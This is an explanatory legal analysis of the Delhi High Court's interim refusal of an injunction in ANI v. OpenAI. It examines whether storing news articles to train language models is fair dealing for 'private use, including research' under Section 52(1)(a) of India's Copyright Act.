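# The Delhi High Court's fair-dealing reasoning on AI training in ANI v. OpenAI

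## What did the Delhi High Court decide, and at what stage of the case?

On 24 July 2026, the Delhi High Court provisionally held that OpenAI does not infringe copyright when it stores a news agency's articles to train the language models behind ChatGPT. The agency, Asian News International (ANI), had sued OpenAI in November 2024 and had asked for an interim injunction, a temporary court order restraining a party until the court decides the suit. Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026) ("the order"). He found that the storage is "fair dealing", a kind of use that Section 52(1)(a) of India's Copyright Act, 1957 exempts from infringement.

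He gave that finding at paragraph 256 and repeated it at paragraph 271, both times as a prima facie view, which a judge forms before trial and may abandon afterwards. At paragraph 274 he added that his observations served only to decide the injunction application and "would have no bearing on the final outcome of the suit". The Hindustan Times explainer *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* begins by stating that OpenAI did not break Indian copyright law, but the court has yet to decide that question. According to the same article, hearings in the full suit were to start on 11 September 2026. ANI has appealed against the order, as Mishra reported in *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

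### The parties and the suit

ANI gathers news and sells it to other news organisations. It has more than 100 bureaus in India and abroad, according to the law firm CMS's running summary of the case. Subscribers receive a non-exclusive licence to use the material commercially, but they may not syndicate it further. ANI also publishes free articles on its own website, which earns advertising revenue. OpenAI develops large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by predicting which word is likely to come next. It offers them to the public through ChatGPT, which has free and subscription versions. ANI was the first Indian media house to sue OpenAI over copyright, according to Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site.

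Justice Bansal divided ANI's complaint into two claims. The training claim is that OpenAI copied and stored ANI's articles to train an LLM. The output claim is that ChatGPT reproduces the articles in its answers to users. A company could win on one claim and lose on the other, and the fair-dealing reasoning applies to the training claim.

In the suit, ANI wants the court to bar OpenAI permanently from using its content, to make the company delete what it has stored, and to award damages of ₹2 crore (20 million rupees), the Hindustan Times explainer reports. In an interim application that was nearly as broad, ANI asked the court to stop OpenAI from storing, publishing, reproducing or otherwise using its works, and to cut off ChatGPT's access to them wherever ANI or its subscribers had published them. ANI wanted this order ex parte, before OpenAI had answered.

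At the first hearing of *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr*, on 19 November 2024, Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court gave OpenAI four weeks to reply. OpenAI's counsel, Amit Sibal, said the company had blocklisted ANI's domain in October 2024 and would leave it out of future training, and the judge recorded the statement. The block covered only ANI's own website, and ANI later objected that OpenAI could still copy the same articles from the sites of ANI's subscribers.

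On the same day the judge framed four issues:

1. whether OpenAI infringes ANI's copyright by storing its material to train ChatGPT;
2. whether OpenAI infringes ANI's copyright by using the material to generate responses for users;
3. whether OpenAI's use qualifies as "fair use" under Section 52 of the Copyright Act;
4. whether Indian courts have jurisdiction, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States.

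The judge decided the issues in a different order, starting with jurisdiction. He held that the court can hear the suit because ANI has its principal office in Delhi and storage on American servers was only the last step in a process that began with access to the articles in India. On outputs, he held that ANI had not shown ChatGPT's responses to be substantial reproductions of its articles. He took issues 1 and 3 together because counsel and the court's experts agreed that they were intertwined. He also corrected his wording of issue 3 to "fair dealing", the term in the Indian statute.

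The experts were two amici curiae, independent specialists whom a court appoints to assist it: Adarsh Ramanujan, an advocate, and Arul George Scaria, a professor at the National Law School of India University. They disagreed on the central question of whether OpenAI's storage of the text infringes copyright. Scaria argued that OpenAI uses the text only to extract patterns, and that storage doesn't infringe unless it leads to reproduction of the work. Ramanujan argued that even a single, temporary act of storage infringes, and that the exception for private use does not cover a corporation like OpenAI. They were closer on the injunction. Ramanujan too warned that a blanket order would hurt millions of Indian users, and pointed out that money could compensate ANI, since it had demanded a licence.

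The Delhi High Court allowed six organisations to intervene, but only to argue the legal issues. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry, which represents record producers, supported ANI. Flux Labs AI, a generative-AI start-up, and two think tanks, IGAP and the Broadband India Forum, supported OpenAI. Justice Bansal heard submissions on 21 days between February 2025 and 27 March 2026, when the court reserved judgment.

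### What an interim injunction requires

ANI applied for an injunction under Order XXXIX of the Code of Civil Procedure, so it had to meet three requirements. It needed a prima facie case, meaning one that looks sound on the papers. The balance of convenience had to favour it, meaning that refusing the injunction would cause ANI more hardship than granting it would cause OpenAI. ANI also had to face irreparable injury, meaning harm that a later award of money could not compensate for.

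ANI failed on all three requirements. The findings on fair dealing and on outputs meant that it had no prima facie case. On the other two requirements, Justice Bansal relied largely on ANI's own conduct. ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers from its website but had not. In a letter of 3 October 2024, it had offered OpenAI a licence to its content for 7.5 million US dollars, so its loss could be measured in money. He thought that money might not, however, compensate OpenAI for the effects of an injunction. ANI had also put nothing on record to show that it had lost subscribers.

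He then weighed public interest as a fourth factor, which he considered especially important in intellectual property cases. He thought an injunction would hold back the growth of AI, particularly the LLMs that Indian developers are building, and would affect millions of ChatGPT users in India, many of whom use it for free.

These findings are a separate ground for the refusal, so an appeal court could reject the entire fair-dealing analysis and still deny ANI the injunction on the basis that damages would be enough. The stage of the case also limited the facts the judge could find. ANI contended that OpenAI keeps the training data permanently so that its models can memorise and repeat it. Justice Bansal did not accept this, and said at paragraph 124 that it was at best a disputed question for trial, where both sides would lead evidence.

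### How the Copyright Act fits together

The fair-dealing question depends on three sections of the Act. Section 14, as published on India Code, the government's database of statutes, defines copyright as a set of exclusive rights. For a literary work, which includes a news article, the first is the right to reproduce it "in any material form", including by storing it electronically "in any medium". The owner also has the exclusive right to issue copies to the public, communicate the work to the public, and translate or adapt it. Under Section 51, a person infringes by doing any of these things without a licence.

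Section 52 then lists acts that do not infringe, in more than thirty clauses on matters as different as setting examination questions and performing music at religious ceremonies. Section 14 grants the owner's rights "subject to the provisions of this Act", which include Section 52. An act covered by Section 52 therefore does not infringe, even if Section 14 would otherwise reserve it to the owner. *Exceptions To Infringement Under Copyright Act, 1957*, from DPIIT, the government department responsible for copyright, describes Section 52 as permitting "limited use" without the owner's authorisation. Justice Bansal read the section more generously, as a source of users' rights.

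OpenAI's defence rests on Section 52(1)(a), which protects "a fair dealing with any work, not being a computer programme", for any of three purposes. As they appear in DPIIT's *Infringement of Copyright*, they are:

- (i) "private or personal use, including research";
- (ii) criticism or review;
- (iii) the reporting of current events and current affairs.

An Explanation to the clause also protects storing a work electronically for the purposes the clause lists. OpenAI relies only on sub-clause (i), so its defence depends on what that sub-clause means.

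American law has no such closed list. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act mentions criticism, teaching and research only as examples, and a defendant may claim fair use for any purpose. The court then weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much the defendant took; and the effect on the market for the original. An Indian defendant must first show that the use was for a listed purpose. Otherwise it is not fair dealing, even if it is harmless or beneficial. The use must also be fair, but the Indian Act does not define fairness or give factors for judging it.

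This makes it harder to apply American rulings on AI training in India. In *Rameshwari Photocopy Services* (2016), a case about a shop at the University of Delhi that photocopied pages from textbooks, a Division Bench (two High Court judges sitting together) held that American decisions applying the four factors have no persuasive value in India. Another Division Bench, in *India TV v. Yashraj Films*, had remarked that Indian courts use the same four factors, but it decided that case on a different ground. Justice Bansal recorded that counsel broadly agreed that the American test does not apply, and he formulated his own factors. He still quoted American judgments at length when applying those factors.

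### How training copies text

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, by having it repeatedly predict text from a large stored collection. Justice Bansal described the process at paragraphs 14 to 24. A developer first gathers hundreds of billions of words, mostly with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. Saving an article's text at this stage creates the first copy. Software then filters the collection, scoring documents for quality and removing toxic material. Next the developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number, so the article also exists as a string of numbers. The developer then converts each token into a vector, a longer numerical description of its meaning. During training, the model receives passages with some words hidden and predicts them. The software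 checks each prediction against the original text and adjusts the model, whose predictions improve with repetition. Afterwards the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of instructions with correct responses, and adjusts it again to make its answers more useful and less harmful.

OpenAI admitted that it stores ANI's articles at least temporarily, but maintained that a model has no access to the data after training. The parties disagree about the later stages, when the articles are turned into tokens and vectors. ANI argued that tokens are its articles in numerical form, and that the vectors are at least an adaptation of them, which would also infringe. OpenAI compared its collection of vectors to a dictionary, which contains learned meanings and no copies of the text. Ramanujan thought that the technical questions about tokens and vectors needed a trial. Justice Bansal did not have to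 resolve them, because one admitted act of temporary storage was enough for Section 14 to apply.

ANI offered little evidence on training. Its plaint, the document that opens a suit, listed 14 articles from August and September 2024. These were published after the training cut-off dates of the models then available, which were April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. ANI gave no other examples, so Justice Bansal found, at paragraph 202, that the plaint gave no factual foundation for a finding of infringement on the training claim. He could have stopped there, but because OpenAI had admitted storing ANI's works in general, he went on to analyse fair dealing without any identified article that OpenAI had used in training.

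### The steps of the reasoning

The analysis of the training claim runs from paragraph 144 to paragraph 256, in four steps:

1. **Storage is reproduction.** Storing an article electronically, even for a short time, is an act that Section 14(a)(i) reserves to the owner. It infringes under Section 51 unless Section 52 covers it.
2. **The purpose test.** The court asks whether OpenAI stores the articles for a purpose listed in Section 52(1)(a). ANI raised three objections: that the exception excludes commercial use, that it requires a non-infringing copy, and that OpenAI's use is not "private or personal use, including research". Justice Bansal rejected all of them and found the test satisfied at paragraph 219.
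3. **The fairness test.** The court asks whether a use for a listed purpose is also fair. Justice Bansal considered whether OpenAI used the articles only for training, whether that use competes with ANI or harms its legitimate interests, and whether ChatGPT serves the public interest. He found for OpenAI on each point, and stated the result at paragraph 255.
4. **No infringement.** With both tests satisfied, Section 52(1)(a) protects the storage, and ANI has no prima facie case on the training claim.

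## Why did training need an exception, and how broadly did the court read it?

OpenAI needed Section 52 because it had admitted in its written submissions that it stored ANI's articles, at least temporarily, during training. Justice Bansal cited those submissions in a footnote to paragraph 202. If such storage were not reproduction, the training claim would have failed without any inquiry into "private use" or "research". OpenAI and its supporters argued for that result. Mondaq's *India's First GenAI Litigation and the Case for a Statutory Licensing Model*, published before the judgment, describes OpenAI's position as being that it did not need to invoke Section 52 for content from a legitimate source.

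### Storage as reproduction

The Act, as passed in 1957, gave the owner of a literary work the right to reproduce it "in any material form". Parliament added the words about electronic storage in 1994, which Justice Bansal understood as an effort to keep pace with technology. He found that the amended Section 14(a)(i) does not distinguish between temporary and permanent storage (paragraphs 145 to 149). He also held that the purpose of the storage does not affect infringement under Section 51. A developer that deletes an article after training has therefore still reproduced it, as he confirmed at paragraph 169.

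Other parts of the Act fit this reading. Section 52(1)(c) protects "transient or incidental storage" for providing electronic links, and Parliament would hardly have needed that clause if short-lived copies fell outside the owner's right. The Explanation to Section 52(1)(a), added in 2012, protects electronic storage for the listed fair-dealing purposes. Justice Bansal treated it at paragraph 161 as the counterpart of the 1994 amendment, which had made storage a form of reproduction.

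### The arguments that storage alone does not infringe

The most ambitious argument was that training is a "non-expressive use". Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but leaves facts, ideas and the rules of grammar free for everyone. A reader takes in the expression, whereas a program that works out which words tend to occur together uses the article as data. On this view, copyright does not control what the program does, even though the program needs a copy to do it. Amit Sibal, for OpenAI, said that training uses grammar, syntax and linguistic patterns, not what is unique in each work. Nobody is supposed to read the stored text. Scaria agreed that the use was non-expressive and so did not infringe.

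Sibal also called the copy a mere intermediate step toward a trained model. He asked the court to read Section 14(a)(i) according to its purpose, not literally, and added that ANI's articles were a minuscule part of the training data. The Broadband India Forum similarly argued that the storage was incidental because the finished models do not contain the works.

Scaria argued more narrowly from the wording. The owner has the right to reproduce the work, "including" by storing it, so he argued that storage matters only as part of a reproduction and is not a separate right. Flux Labs reached the same conclusion from the purpose of copyright law, which in its view is to stop others from circulating a work. Scaria also warned that a duty to obtain a licence from every copyright holder would be hard to meet and would hinder small Indian developers.

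Ramanujan, who thought that even one temporary copy infringes, answered that under Section 51 it does not matter whether the copy was made to mine the text for data. He added that training copies do not qualify for the Act's separate protection of "transient" or "incidental" copies. The Digital News Publishers Association argued that the phrases "any medium" and "any material form" are broad enough to cover text that no human can read. It also argued that the Act does not distinguish between expressive and non-expressive uses. It said that the American court in *Kadrey v. Meta* had rejected an argument that relied on this distinction, and that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another American case, had noted that the developer chose books for their expressive qualities.

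ANI's counsel, Sidhant Kumar, went further and argued that training uses only ANI's expression, because OpenAI feeds the model ANI's sentences and not the events they report. This argument has some force, because the software checks the model's predictions against the original text, so training depends on the order in which a journalist put the words. The model may still retain mostly general patterns. "Non-expressive" therefore describes the intended result of training better than it describes the copying, which is what Section 14 concerns.

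Justice Bansal agreed with Ramanujan, holding at paragraph 148 that electronic storage amounts to reproduction, which defeats Scaria's argument from the wording. That argument was weak anyway. If storage infringed only when it led to further reproduction, the 1994 amendment would have added almost nothing, since the further reproduction would infringe by itself. The Flux Labs argument also conflicted with an earlier Delhi ruling on photocopied textbooks, in *University of Oxford v. Rameshwari Photocopy Services*. The single judge in that case had held that infringement is complete once someone reproduces the work, whether or not they distribute the copies, as Nandrajog (2016) recounted when the case reached the Division Bench.

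The argument that ANI's works make up only a tiny share of the data is also weak. Copyright covers a work "or any substantial part thereof", and a developer that saves a whole article has taken all of that work, however many others it saves. The Federation of Indian Publishers made this reply, but Justice Bansal did not discuss it in his findings on storage.

He did not discuss "non-expressive use" by name either. Once he had held that purpose is irrelevant to infringement, the argument could not help OpenAI at this stage. He later relied on its factual points, however, considering the extraction of patterns when he asked whether training is research, and the difference between a chatbot and a news service when he asked whether the use was fair. This left OpenAI with a narrower defence. A ruling that non-expressive copying never infringes would have covered any developer training a model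 in this way, for any purpose and without any test of fairness, whereas Section 52 requires a developer to show both a permitted purpose and fairness. Geist, in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, likewise traced the importance of fair dealing in this case to the finding on temporary copies.

### Section 52 as a source of users' rights

ANI argued that the court should read Section 52 narrowly because it is an exception to the owner's rights. OpenAI argued for a broad reading. The Act does not define the general words "private" and "research", so the choice of reading determines whether the owner or the user gets the benefit of any doubt about what they cover.

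Justice Bansal began with the structure of the Act. He pointed to the opening words of Section 14, which make the owner's rights subject to Section 52, and to Section 2(m), which defines an "infringing copy" as one made "in contravention of the provisions of this Act". He concluded that a court cannot decide whether storage infringes without considering Section 52 at the same time.

This is sound, but it does not show that Section 52 is broad. Both sides could accept that an act covered by Section 52 does not infringe and still disagree about which acts it covers. Justice Bansal relied on three Delhi decisions and a Canadian one to support a broad reading of the section.

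The clearest Indian support comes from Bhat (2008), in *University of Oxford v. Narendera Publishing House*, a dispute over guide books that reproduced excerpts from textbooks. Justice Bhat held that courts must give Section 52 "a liberal construction in harmony with the objectives of copyright law". He tied this to a balance between the owner's exclusive rights and the public's interest in a rich stock of material to draw on, and added that the section must also discourage "blatant plagiarism". His ruling was itself interim, and it did not depend on fair dealing alone, because he had also provisionally found that Oxford's claim to copyright in the questions, the answers and their arrangement was insubstantial.

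A Division Bench of the Delhi High Court heard the appeal together with a similar case about a Cambridge grammar book, and decided both in *Syndicate of the Press of the University of Cambridge v. B.D. Bhandari* (2011). The single judge in the grammar case had seen no originality in the book's exercises. The Division Bench found them obviously creative, so it could not resolve the dispute by holding that Cambridge had no copyright. Justice Bansal read the judgment as a whole to mean that Section 52 is not an exception to Section 51 and should be read liberally.

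*Bhandari* is a doubtful authority for that. The passage he quoted at paragraph 152 says that "all the cases of fair dealing are infringements", which the law then examines in the light of considerations such as access and affordability. Ramanujan drew a similar approach from the same judgment, with a court first asking whether there is infringement and then whether an exception excuses it. Taken literally, the statement cannot be right, because under Section 52 the listed acts "shall not constitute an infringement". The judges probably meant that fair dealing involves acts that would otherwise infringe, since they were contrasting it with the public domain, where nobody owns the work and no question of infringement arises. In the next paragraph they told courts to ask only whether the defendant meets the conditions of the clause it relies on.

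So the sentence does not rule out Justice Bansal's reading, but the passage does not establish it. Elsewhere in *Bhandari*, the judges read a different clause of Section 52 strictly, limiting an exemption for teaching to teachers and pupils and refusing it to a publisher. They still ruled for the guide-book makers, reasoning that a guide book serves a different purpose from a textbook.

*Rameshwari* gives Justice Bansal firmer support, though not in the part of the appeal judgment that he stressed. He wrote at paragraph 153 that the Division Bench had noted counsel's agreement that Section 52 is neither a proviso nor an exception to Section 51. That remark comes from Justice Nandrajog's summary of the arguments for the publishers and the organisations supporting them, and is not a finding. The same lawyers also said that the owner's right remains "in its full glory" even where Section 52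 makes an act permissible, and that anyone using this privilege must not harm the owner's interests. They accepted the description of Section 52 that Justice Bansal relied on, but wanted the section read narrowly.

The single judge in *Rameshwari* is the better authority, since he held that courts should read the rights of the people named in Section 52 broadly. The Division Bench was more guarded. It read a general fairness requirement into the teaching clause, although Parliament had not written one, but applied it generously, allowing as much copying as the teaching required.

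The language of users' rights comes from Canada. In *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), legal publishers sued over a law library that photocopied their material for lawyers. The Supreme Court of Canada called fair dealing "a user's right" and an integral part of the country's Copyright Act, and held that courts must not interpret it restrictively. It also read "research" broadly enough to include research for profit. However, the passage Justice Bansal quoted is more measured than his own conclusion. The Canadian judges wanted a "fair and balanced reading" of both owners' and users' rights, and they required the defendant to prove that a dealing was fair.

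Geist, a Canadian law professor, regards *CCH* as the foundation of the fair-dealing analysis and credits Scaria with bringing the framework to the court. He also notes that the Indian Supreme Court had already drawn on *CCH* for its test of originality in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2008). That precedent makes the borrowing less unusual, but *CCH* is still not binding in India. In *Rameshwari*, Nandrajog had warned that small differences in statutory language can matter when a court uses foreign decisions. Justice Bansal could have reached a liberal reading from *Narendera* and the single judge's ruling in *Rameshwari* alone, but *CCH* allowed him to call the result a right.

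The court held at paragraph 167 that Section 52 "independently defines the rights/privileges of a user" and calls for a "broad and liberal interpretation". SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on an Indian intellectual-property blog, describes this as a welcome advance on two earlier Delhi decisions, *Wiley Eastern* (1995) and *Hamar Television* (2010), which had linked Section 52 to the constitutional freedom of expression. The wider basis helps OpenAI because freedom of expression is a more obvious reason to protect a critic or a reporter than a company training a model.

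The phrase has less practical effect than the commentator's enthusiasm suggests. Justice Bansal used the idea only to decide how generously to read Section 52. A full right might entitle a user to demand access to a work, but he gave OpenAI no such claim and accepted that ANI was free to block OpenAI's crawlers.

He also found some support for a generous reading in the clause's history. Parliament amended Section 52(1)(a) in 1994 and 2012, and he took the amendments as intended to widen it. According to the notes to the 1994 bill, an "unduly narrow interpretation" of the original words, "private study", might lead to harassment of the public.

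### Is the list exhaustive?

Ramanujan also relied on the word "namely" in Section 52(1), which provides that the "following acts" do not infringe, "namely" those listed in its clauses. He and the Federation of Indian Publishers took this to mean that the list is complete and that a court may not extend it.

There is precedent for treating Section 52's list of permitted acts as closed. In *Super Cassettes v. Chintamani Rao*, the Delhi High Court described the section as listing those acts "carefully and exhaustively". Narula and Bajaj (2025) cited that ruling in *ANI v OpenAI*, an article written before the OpenAI judgment. On a strict reading, they wrote, widening fair dealing is mainly up to the legislature, and it seemed that Parliament would have to amend the Act to deal with new technology.

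Justice Bansal did not directly answer the argument that the word "namely" makes the list of purposes closed, but his method is compatible with a closed list. Reading a listed purpose liberally broadens what its words cover without adding a new purpose. If OpenAI had claimed only that it was promoting innovation, it would have failed his purpose test, however valuable the innovation.

In *Chintamani Rao*, a television channel wanted to use film clips and sound recordings under the fair-dealing clause, which then named only literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works. The judge refused to read films and recordings into the clause, because the Act recognises them as separate classes of work. Parliament later changed the clause to cover "any work". Unlike the channel, OpenAI relied on words already in the clause.

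The more broadly a court reads the listed exceptions, the harder it is to distinguish interpreting the list from adding to it. The Federation pointed out that the Act has no specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. If a court read "research" to cover all such analysis, it would create much the same exception without changing the list. A liberal approach can settle doubts about what a listed word covers, but it cannot give the word a meaning it does not support. OpenAI therefore still had to show that a company's training of a commercial model falls within "private or personal use, including research".

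## Can a company's use be "private"?

OpenAI argued that it stores ANI's articles for a "private" use that includes "research". It relied on "private", not "personal", so its defence depends on whether a company can make private use of a work. ANI and Ramanujan said only a human can. Justice Bansal ruled for OpenAI on this point at paragraphs 202 to 211, relying on dictionaries, the history of the clause, a Supreme Court decision about a ballet, and how OpenAI keeps its training data.

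### Three versions of the clause

Parliament has worded Section 52(1)(a)(i) in three different ways, which the Delhi High Court set out at paragraphs 157 to 160:

| Year | Protected purpose | Works covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | "research or private study" | literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works |
| 1994 | "private use, including research" | the same, but not computer programmes |
| 2012 | "private or personal use, including research" | any work except computer programmes |

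In the 1957 version, "private" described only study, so nobody had to show that research was private. In 1994 Parliament replaced "study" with the wider word "use" and made research part of private use. Canada's clause still lists "research" and "private study" separately, which is why the judges in *CCH* could say that research is not limited to "private contexts". Justice Bansal treated the Canadian and Indian clauses as equivalent, but *CCH* is no guide to what "private" means in the Indian clause, where private use includes research.

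The word "including" determines how closely the Indian clause ties research to privacy. If it introduces an example, the research must itself be private or personal. If it extends the phrase, a company's training qualifies as long as it counts as research, even if it is neither private nor personal. Justice Bansal did not choose between these readings. He found that OpenAI's use was both private and research, and concluded at paragraph 219 that it fell under the phrase as a whole.

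The only official explanation he quoted for any of the changes is the 1994 bill's warning that a narrow reading of "private study" might lead to harassment. Individuals who copy things for themselves are the most likely to suffer such harassment. In Bar and Bench's *Has "private use" become an AI safe harbour?*, Chaitanya Kumar Verma, in-house counsel to a venture capital fund, argues that lawmakers wanted to protect everyday people from harassment over casual copying, and that the court has turned this protection into a corporate exemption.

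Verma is probably right about whom Parliament had in mind. But Parliament dealt with the problem by changing "study" to "use" and left "private" as it was. The 1994 amendment therefore widened what someone may do with a copy but gives little guidance on who may do it.

The parliamentary record adds little. A motion in the lower house (Lok Sabha, 1992) proposed sending the bill that led to the 1994 Act to a joint committee of both houses, and a member laid the committee's report before the upper house a year later (Rajya Sabha, 1993). At the final stage, the upper house approved clauses 2 to 24 together, without amending them or discussing what they meant (Rajya Sabha, *The Copyright (Amendment) Bill, 1994*, 1994).

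The 2012 amendment began as *The Copyright (Amendment) Bill, 2010*, which gives no reason for adding "personal". Its statement of objects lists nineteen aims, from performers' rights to licences for broadcasters, and none concerns who may make private use of a work. The notes on clauses paraphrase the new words as "private and personal use", although the clause itself has "or". Drafters who thought the difference between the two words was important would probably have been more careful, but a loose paraphrase is weak evidence of what Parliament meant. A standing committee of the Rajya Sabha also reported on the bill, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation. Justice Bansal's history of the clause uses neither committee's report.

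There is no official reason for the addition of "personal", so each side has supplied its own. Verma writes that Parliament added the word to "double down on protecting individuals". At paragraph 209, Justice Bansal took the successive amendments as support for a wide meaning of "private". The 2012 Act extended the clause to films and sound recordings, added news reporting as a purpose and protected electronic storage. But those changes concern what people may copy and why, and do not show that Parliament also wanted to let more kinds of people copy. Parliament may have added "personal" because the clause now covered films and recordings, so that someone could copy a song to listen to at home. That is a guess, but it fits the word better than a plan to include companies.

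Even some supporters of broad exceptions associated private use with individuals under the older wording. The *Civil society submission on Copyright (Amendment) Bill, 2010* praised India's "widely-worded right of fair dealing for private use" because it recognised that "individual use and large-scale commercial misuse are different". The submission is a lobbying document, so it cannot prove what Parliament intended.

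### What the dictionaries support

Scaria gave the court definitions of "private" from two dictionaries. One Merriam-Webster definition covers things reserved for a particular "person, group, or class", and another covers those belonging to an individual or a company. Cambridge defines the word as "only for one person or group and not for everyone". Justice Bansal concluded at paragraph 208 that "private" can apply to a closed group or a company. He thought that "personal" might be limited to individuals, but "private" would include "other private entities, including private companies".

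The definitions support him on closed groups. People call a company's internal memo private even when more than one employee may read it. But the remark about "private companies" relies on a different sense of the word. A private company is private because of who owns it, whereas the clause is about private *use*. A privately owned theatre gives public performances, and a government laboratory can keep its papers internal. If ownership were the test, a state-run developer would lose the protection that OpenAI enjoys for the same training, which Parliament is unlikely to have wanted.

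OpenAI encouraged this confusion by presenting its case as private use by a private entity, as the Hindustan Times explainer put it. Some lawyers have since summarised the ruling in similar terms. Bhalla and Singhal, in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, emphasise that "private" covers private companies, and SpicyIP reports that it covers "juristic entities", meaning organisations that the law treats as persons. *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a blog post by the law firm Intepat, also reports that finding, but explains that OpenAI's use was private because the works sat in a closed space that the public could not enter. This is the better explanation because it concerns the use and would apply equally to a public body.

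### "Private" beside "personal"

In ordinary English, a company can have private papers, but "private" may have a narrower meaning in a clause that also contains "personal". Ramanujan relied on *noscitur a sociis* (Latin for "it is known by its companions"), a rule under which a court interprets a doubtful word by the words around it. He argued that "private" and "personal" overlap and draw meaning from each other, so the phrase as a whole covers only individuals.

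Justice Bansal replied at paragraph 209 that if "private" and "personal" were interchangeable, "private" would be "otiose", meaning it would add nothing. Courts usually presume that Parliament does not waste words. But "private" has been in the clause since 1957 and Parliament added "personal" in 2012, so if the words mean the same thing, "personal" is the superfluous one.

The redundancy argument counts against Justice Bansal's own reading at least as much as against Ramanujan's. He held that "private" covers individuals, closed groups and companies, while "personal" may cover individuals alone. Every personal use would then already be a private use, and Parliament would have achieved nothing by adding "personal".

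His reading can still be defended, though he did not make this argument. Some personal uses are not private. A person who copies a poem and reads it to a friend in a crowded park is using it personally, but not in a closed setting. On this view, "personal" describes whose needs the use serves, and "private" describes who can access the work. Neither word is then redundant, and a company's use can be private.

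Verma draws nearly the same distinction to attack the ruling. He defines personal use as using something for yourself, and private use as using it "in your own private space". Under these definitions, an individual-only reading need not make either word redundant, which is a good answer to paragraph 209. But they don't show that this reading is right, because OpenAI also has a space of its own and nothing in Verma's definition of "private" excludes it.

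"Personal use" appeared in Section 52 before 2012. *The Copyright (Amendment) Bill 1999* (Parliament of India, 1999) proposed a separate clause for computer programmes, now Section 52(1)(ad), which lets someone copy a "personally legally obtained copy" for "non-commercial personal use". "Personal" there seems to refer to the needs of whoever obtained the programme, which fits Verma's definition. The clause does not use the word "private", so it cannot show how the two words differ.

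Justice Bansal also answered the claim that "private" and "personal" are interchangeable, but Ramanujan had said only that they overlap. Drafters often add an overlapping word to remove a doubt, and the 2010 bill lists "certain changes for clarity" among its general objects. If Parliament added "personal" for clarity, a court should not expect it to cover a new set of cases.

Ramanujan's rule has weaknesses of its own. With only two words, it gives a court no way to decide which should affect the meaning of the other, and "personal" could as easily take a wider meaning from "private". "Research" also appears next to them, and universities, hospitals and companies all do research. Between 1994 and 2012, the clause said "private use" without "personal". If an institution could rely on those words then, adding a further permitted use after the word "or" would have been an odd way for Parliament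 to exclude it. Ramanujan therefore has to show, without relying on "personal", that "private use" was already limited to individuals before 2012.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Malini Mallya*

A Supreme Court decision from that period could have settled whether institutions can make private use. Justice Bansal thought he had one in Justice Sinha's January 2009 opinion in *Academy of General Edu., Manipal & Anr. Versus B. Malini Mallya*.

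The dispute concerned Yakshagana, a traditional form of dance drama. The writer Shivarama Karanth developed a new version of it while he was a director of the Academy's institute. He left his copyrights to Malini Mallya, who had worked for him for many years. In 2001, after his death, the Academy performed one of his ballets in New Delhi without Mallya's permission, and she sued. The trial court declared that Mallya owned the copyright in seven ballets and barred the Academy from performing them in Karanth's distinctive manner. The Karnataka High Court dismissed the Academy's appeal but allowed it to stage the ballets in that manner if it complied with the Copyright Act.

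In the Supreme Court, the Academy's counsel conceded that Karanth's changes were original enough for copyright. He objected to the form of the injunction, arguing that the Academy, "as an institution or otherwise", could use the ballets under three clauses of Section 52. These were clause (a), on fair dealing; clause (i), which then covered performances by the staff and students of an educational institution before a limited audience; and clause (l), on performances by amateur clubs to non-paying audiences.

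Justice Sinha, writing for three judges, agreed that the High Court should have said the Academy could rely on all three clauses. He described the fair-dealing clause and added that the injunction would not apply "if some performance or dance" came within it. He used the same conditional wording for the other two clauses. The court modified the injunction accordingly and dismissed the appeal.

At paragraph 210, however, Justice Bansal wrote that the Supreme Court had held that a dance performance at an educational institution "amounted to 'private use'" under Section 52(1)(a)(i). The passages he quoted do not contain that holding, and the Supreme Court did not find that the New Delhi performance, or any other, was private use. It said that the injunction would not stop performances that met the conditions of Section 52, and left open which performances those might be. A Deccan Herald report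 likewise said that the judgment upheld Mallya's copyright and set out the conditions on which the Academy could stage the ballets in future.

The other clauses make Justice Bansal's description harder to accept. When Justice Sinha considered the Academy as an educational institution, he relied on clause (i) and said that a performance had to come within it "strictly". That clause limited the audience to staff, students, parents and others connected with the institution. Those limits would serve little purpose if a performance by an educational institution were private use anyway.

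OpenAI still has some support from the Supreme Court, which accepted that an institution could, at least in principle, rely on clause (a). But clause (a) also protected criticism and review, which Justice Sinha mentioned together with private use. An institution can publish a review, so his statement makes sense even if only individuals can claim private use.

Ramanujan dismissed the remark about institutions as *sub silentio*, meaning that the court passed over the point without considering it, so later courts need not treat it as precedent. That goes slightly too far, because the Academy's counsel had raised the position of institutions. But the Supreme Court gave no reasons for thinking that an institution's use can be private, and did not discuss what "private" means. It was also applying the 1994 wording, so it had no reason to compare "private" with "personal". *Malini Mallya* is therefore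 consistent with Justice Bansal's reading but does not require it.

### Closed storage and a public product

At paragraph 211, Justice Bansal found that OpenAI stores the articles "in a closed space without access to the public". He wrote that only the models can access the data and that the public can neither view nor download it, and he concluded that the use was "purely private". *Llama in India*, a post on the technology-law blog TechnoLlama, agrees that the use is private because the copies never go to the public. Its author says he has repeatedly made the same argument.

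The claim that only models can reach the data is probably too strong, since OpenAI's engineers can presumably open the files they collect and filter. This would not affect the result, because Justice Bansal's definition of private use includes use within a closed group. It would matter if the articles were sent outside the group. He distinguished *TIPS Industries v. Wynk Music* on this basis at paragraphs 188 and 189. In that Bombay case, a streaming service had tried to rely on its listeners' private use. Wynk supplied songs to the public, whereas OpenAI never releases its training data, either as text or as tokens. Intepat infers that the reasoning would not cover a developer who gave third parties access to its stored collection. A group that publishes its training dataset would therefore have a weaker claim to private use than a company that keeps its dataset secret, even if the group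 earned nothing from it.

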